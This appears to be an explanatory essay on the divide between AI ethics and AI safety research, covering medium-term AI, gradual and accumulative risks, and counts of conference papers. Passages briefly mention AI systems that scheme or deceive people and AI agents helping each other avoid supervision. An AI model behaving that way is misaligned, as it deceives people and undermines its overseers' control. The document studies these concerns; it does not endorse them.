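They defined the middle range by what AI does, not by a date. At present, AI mostly helps with decisions that a person or organisation already makes, such as whether a bank should approve a loan. In the middle range, AI would do things on a scale that no single decision-maker handles now, such as coordinating production across a whole economy, but people would still largely control it. Their other examples were AI that takes over some of the work of courts and legislatures, and AI that greatly increases a government's power to influence its citizens.

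Parson and colleagues also named subjects that researchers on both sides of the split already studied, including job losses, autonomous weapons and systems that score people's reputations. These are large subjects, so the middle ground between near-term and long-term research was never empty. Parson and colleagues did not count papers, so it is hard to tell how much less attention the other subjects in that middle ground received.

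Writing in 2020, Baum knew of only two earlier publications that explicitly identified the medium term as a subject worth dedicated attention, both by Parson's group. But he added that much other work touched on medium-term topics. An economist who forecasts employment in 2035, for example, is studying the medium term even if the paper doesn't use that phrase.

Baum uses the B-52H bomber to show how long a current system can matter. The US Air Force plans to fly the plane, which dates from the 1960s, into the 2050s. A 2016 report found that some American nuclear weapon systems still used floppy disks from the 1970s. Targeting software installed in a bomber today could therefore still be in use in 30 years.

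He hoped the medium term would interest both sides, because it might be close enough for presentists and important enough for futurists. But he also saw that it could be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. If human-level AI were 500 years away, there could be centuries that neither group wanted to study. Clearer labels would not end the neglect in that case, because it would come from what people care about.

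Baum looked for common ground in four areas and found mixed support. The strongest case was government institutions, which can last a long time. The United Nations Security Council, for example, has had the same five permanent seats since 1945. It was less clear whether AI developers would cooperate, or whether companies could make money from the technology that leads to human-level AI. That last medium-term question soon became a current one, as companies that want to build such AI have since sold chatbots to millions of people.

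### Why the middle is hard to study

In July 2019, 80 researchers, professionals and students met in Edmonton, Canada, to work on AI's effects on society. In *Artificial Intelligence’s Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, the organisers, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019), offered a different explanation for the gap in research on the middle range. Technical AI researchers and philosophers are often comfortable with speculation, and superintelligence gives them elegant theoretical problems. Most other researchers are in disciplines that "frown on speculation" and prefer evidence from the present or past. The middle range has no simple theory for the first group and no record for the second to examine.

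If this is right, the habits of different disciplines created the two groups, and the topics between them would be just as neglected without the labels. Parson and colleagues admitted that they were being "a little glib", and they had no data on why researchers chose their subjects. Their explanation does fit the later survey by Bo and colleagues, in which researchers from different disciplines rated AI's risks similarly but preferred different methods.

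The University of Cambridge essay on moving beyond the two terms describes a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. People cannot easily predict a technology's effects before they develop it, and by the time the effects are clear, it is often too late to change them. The essay therefore recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead.

A simple model shows why such a period might exist. Suppose that our ability to predict an effect $h$ years ahead falls as $e^{-h/10}$, while our ability to change it rises as $1 - e^{-h/10}$. If a study is useful only to the extent that we can do both, its value is:

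$$V(h) = e^{-h/10}\,(1 - e^{-h/10})$$

This is 0.09 for effects one year ahead, peaks at 0.25 at about seven years, and falls to 0.05 at thirty. But if AI changes so fast that our ability to predict falls as $e^{-h/3}$, the best time to look at is less than three years ahead, and the peak is only 0.10. Nobody knows the real rates, so the dilemma is a reason to look some distance ahead, but not to choose 5 to 15 years in particular.

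Systems of intermediate ability had already received some attention before Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Whittlestone co-wrote, recommended the term "transformative AI" for systems that could change society greatly without matching human intelligence, and proposed three levels of transformation.

### Dangers that build up gradually

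The best example of a topic that falls between the two groups is the possibility that many ordinary harms add up to a permanent disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this "accumulative" risk with "decisive" risk, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe.

Suppose a country can survive any crisis with a severity of up to 10. False news made with AI, mass unemployment and attacks on public services then each lower this limit by 2, leaving it at 4. The country can no longer survive a banking collapse with a severity of 5. Someone who studies only false news sees a limited harm, and someone who looks only for a single overwhelming event may miss the danger.

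One reason people missed this danger may be that some of them defined existential catastrophe in a way that excludes accumulating harms. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes it as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". This supports the view that categories can hide a topic, but the category here concerns how a disaster happens, not when.

Kasirzadeh's work also supports the view that crossing between the fields helps. The harms in the paper, such as manipulation, surveillance and discrimination, come from research in AI ethics, and Kasirzadeh had helped write a 2022 taxonomy of the risks of language models. The paper combines this knowledge with the other field's question of how humanity could suffer an unrecoverable collapse.

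However, Kasirzadeh suggests that the two literatures grew apart because of differences in their technical models and worldviews, which don't depend on the labels "near-term" and "long-term". People who worried about decisive risk mostly imagined AI agents that pursue goals, while AI ethics covered many other kinds of software. Many prominent people on the existential-risk side were also longtermists or effective altruists, which put off some ethics researchers.

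The long-term group had not completely overlooked the idea of a gradual disaster either. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *What Failure Looks Like* on an online forum. Part of it describes a world in which machines get better at achieving what people can measure, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people actually want, and people slowly lose the ability to correct this.

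In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a fuller version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people. For example, a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies might care less about what voters want. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states that rely on oil revenue.

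The changes could also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation could use the money to influence politics, and weaker laws could then speed up automation. People could lose control this way without any AI system rebelling. The argument depends on whether voters could protect their power by law while they still had it, and on whether people could use AI to defend their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues reasoned mostly from how institutions work, so they could not measure how likely the outcome is.

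Gradual disempowerment starts with ordinary automation and ends with an existential catastrophe, so it fits neither the near-term nor the long-term category. Yet most of the people who proposed it came from AI safety. Institutions concerned with the long term had also supported earlier research on the middle range. Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on existential risk, paid for Parson's project, and Baum ran an institute that studied global catastrophes.

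Research on gradual risks also grew during and after the bitter public arguments of 2023, while the division was still strong, so the split may have delayed this research but did not prevent it. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had also given people a practical reason to think about how AI might gradually change society.

### A count of 69,290 conference papers

These examples come from a few well-known papers. In November 2026, Silva and Oduro reported on a much larger set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three specialise in ethics and society. They used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as ethics, safety, reliability or other research. A second check confirmed 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

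Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. Silva and Oduro counted only work on highly capable systems as safety and put most other research on robust software in the reliability class. A broader definition of safety might have put it ahead earlier.

They wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and concluded that it does not. Their definitions explain some of the results better than others:

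| Result | Figure | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at the seven general conferences | 97.1% | These conferences publish 97.5% of all the papers |
| Safety papers that mention harm to people | 11.3% | Catastrophic risk alone does not count as harm to people |
| Safety papers that name Black communities | 0 of 2,182 | Most work on social bias counts as ethics |
| Papers on race that describe racial harm in safety terms | 3 of 254 | The model judged the wording separately from the class |

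The three ethics conferences had 63 safety papers, more than the roughly 54 they would have had if safety papers were spread evenly over all the conferences. The 97.1% is therefore not proof that safety researchers avoid ethics conferences.

The 11.3% figure mostly measures how often safety papers discuss ordinary social harms. An abstract about stopping AI from helping terrorists cause a pandemic might not count as mentioning harm to people, even though the work is meant to save lives. Still, the figure hardly changed as the field grew rapidly, rising from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

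No safety papers named Black communities, but about 40 would have if they had done so as often as ethics papers did. Part of this difference comes from how the papers were sorted, since a paper about racial bias in a chatbot would normally be classed as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and look for evidence that the sorting cannot explain. One of their safety categories covers tests for harmful output, which they define to include biased and unfair output, yet none of its 91 papers makes race a major subject. The model read only abstracts, so some of these papers may discuss race in the main text.

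They also looked at papers on how methods for reducing toxic speech can cause bias, especially against speakers of African American English. These papers describe the problem as an ethical issue, although safety researchers use such methods too.

This is good evidence that safety researchers have paid too little attention to a problem, but not that the problem went unstudied. Researchers had written about it since at least 2020, often at general conferences. The division between ethics and safety may have kept safety researchers from following that work. Another possible cause is that machine-learning conferences publish little about race in either field. At the four conferences counted, only 30 of the 3,307 safety and ethics papers focused on race.

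### Rare topics inside each field

If a lack of papers proved that the split had hidden a topic, AI safety would also have hidden its own main concerns. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the catastrophic risks that the field is best known for:

- 14 on AI systems that scheme or deceive people
- 11 on tests for dangerous abilities
- 2 on controlling systems that may not be trustworthy
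- 1 on biological weapons.

All four subjects clearly belong to AI safety, so a gap between AI safety and AI ethics cannot explain why they are rare. AI ethics also has a rarely studied subject of its own. Only 27 of the 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about surveillance and policing, even though police software helped start the public quarrel in 2016.

The count of 28 probably understates the work on these dangers. It assigns each paper one main subject, so a paper about tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon would usually be classed under attacks on models. It also leaves out preprints and blog posts. Tests of unreleased models require access that few outsiders have, and some results may be too dangerous to publish.

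These explanations apply equally to topics between the fields. Silva and Oduro found 19 papers on the safety of several AI systems acting together, and fewer on either scheming or dangerous abilities, which are central safety topics. A critic who blames the split for the small number of papers on interacting systems needs to explain why there are even fewer on these central topics.

### Five openings for joint work

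Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh based the five subjects they recommend for joint work on the 163 papers that they did not class as disengaged. They had a language model group these papers' arguments into 15 themes, and did not compare the result with an independent judgement. Some of the five subjects are much more common than others:

| Opening | How common it is in the 163 papers |
|---|---|
| What tests of AI can establish | 75% of ethics papers and 76% of safety papers |
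| How safeguards conflict with each other | 63% to 74%, depending on how the papers treat the other field, discuss the limits of safeguards |
| How to balance openness and security | The only theme whose share differed significantly between kinds of paper |
| Whether many AI systems are safe together | 6 papers |
| How the public can oversee competing developers | Oversight appears in 34% of the safety papers that bridge the fields and 5% of the ethics papers that do so |

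A topic can be an opening for joint work without being neglected. Three quarters of the papers already discuss whether tests of AI are reliable, but the two fields lack a shared account of the subject.

Ethics researchers have studied public oversight too, but they have rarely applied this knowledge to the race between AI developers. Silva and Oduro counted 178 ethics papers mainly about auditing, which lets outsiders inspect AI systems, compared with 13 safety papers. Yet only one of the 21 ethics papers that bridge the fields discusses public oversight.

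The safety of many AI systems together is the rarest of the 15 themes, although it is important. Suppose a new trick has a 1% chance of fooling any one fraud-detection program. If ten banks use independent programs, the trick is almost certain not to fool all ten, but if they all use the same program, there is a 1% chance that it fools every bank at once. Testing each bank's software separately would give the same result in both cases. AI agents could also work together in harmful ways that would not show up when they are tested one at a time.

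Researchers in both fields have reasons to care about collective safety. Safety researchers may worry that AI agents will help each other avoid supervision, and ethics researchers may worry that one company's hiring software will reject the same person at every firm that uses it. Collective safety is therefore a strong candidate for a topic that the split has hidden.

However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the six papers among only 163, out of a collection of 3,555. Computer scientists have held conferences on interacting software agents for more than two decades. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a mathematical study of what happens when many employers use the same algorithm. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues surveyed the dangers of interacting AI systems in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. There is substantial research on the subject, but few papers seem to combine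 what ethics and safety researchers know about it.

### A direct test for missing links

Information scientists have a way to look for knowledge that two groups of researchers could combine but have not. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago introduced it in 1986 with the example of Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow too much in the cold. Some papers reported that patients with Raynaud's had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped too easily. Other papers, by diet researchers, reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump.

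Research on fish oil and research on Raynaud's did not cite each other, and until Swanson, nobody had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In a small trial reported in 1989, fish oil delayed symptoms in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not in the other patients.

The general method is to find a subject A that one literature connects to B, and a subject C that another literature connects to B. If no paper connects A to C, the pair may be a missed opportunity. An example in AI might look like this:

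- **A.** Safety researchers find that chatbots trained on people's ratings learn to agree with their users.
- **B.** People trust advice more when it agrees with them.
- **C.** Ethics researchers find that officials rely too much on software when they decide who receives welfare payments.

Together, these raise the question of whether software that learns from officials' ratings would strengthen the officials' prejudices. A researcher would then search law, psychology and public administration as well as AI to see whether anyone had studied it.

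Some pairs will be missing simply because both subjects are rare. If $n_A$ of $N$ papers discuss A and $n_C$ discuss C, the number that would discuss both by chance is:

$$\text{expected papers} = \frac{n_A \, n_C}{N}$$

If a collection of 6,000 papers includes 900 on privacy and 800 on interpretability, chance alone would produce 120 papers on both, so finding only five would be striking. If each subject had only 30 papers, the expected overlap would be 0.15 papers, so finding none would mean very little.

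To test the claim about the split, researchers could apply the method to papers published up to 2020 and list the missing pairs. Experts who did not know which fields the pairs came from could rate their importance. The researchers could then compare ethics and safety with two groups inside one field, such as privacy and fairness specialists. If important pairs were missing much more often between ethics and safety, after allowing for differences in method and cost, the split would be a likely cause.

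Papers published after 2020 would provide a further check. If most of the missing pairs later appeared in work by people who had published in both fields, that would suggest that working in both helps to uncover topics. If most appeared in work by newcomers or people from other disciplines, the division between ethics and safety would look less important.

With a simple search, this method could show a link as missing when it exists, because researchers in the two fields use different words for similar things, such as "opacity" and "lack of interpretability." It also finds only new connections between subjects that people already study, so it would miss a subject nobody has written about. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their collection of papers with its subject labels, so other researchers could try the method without building their own collection.
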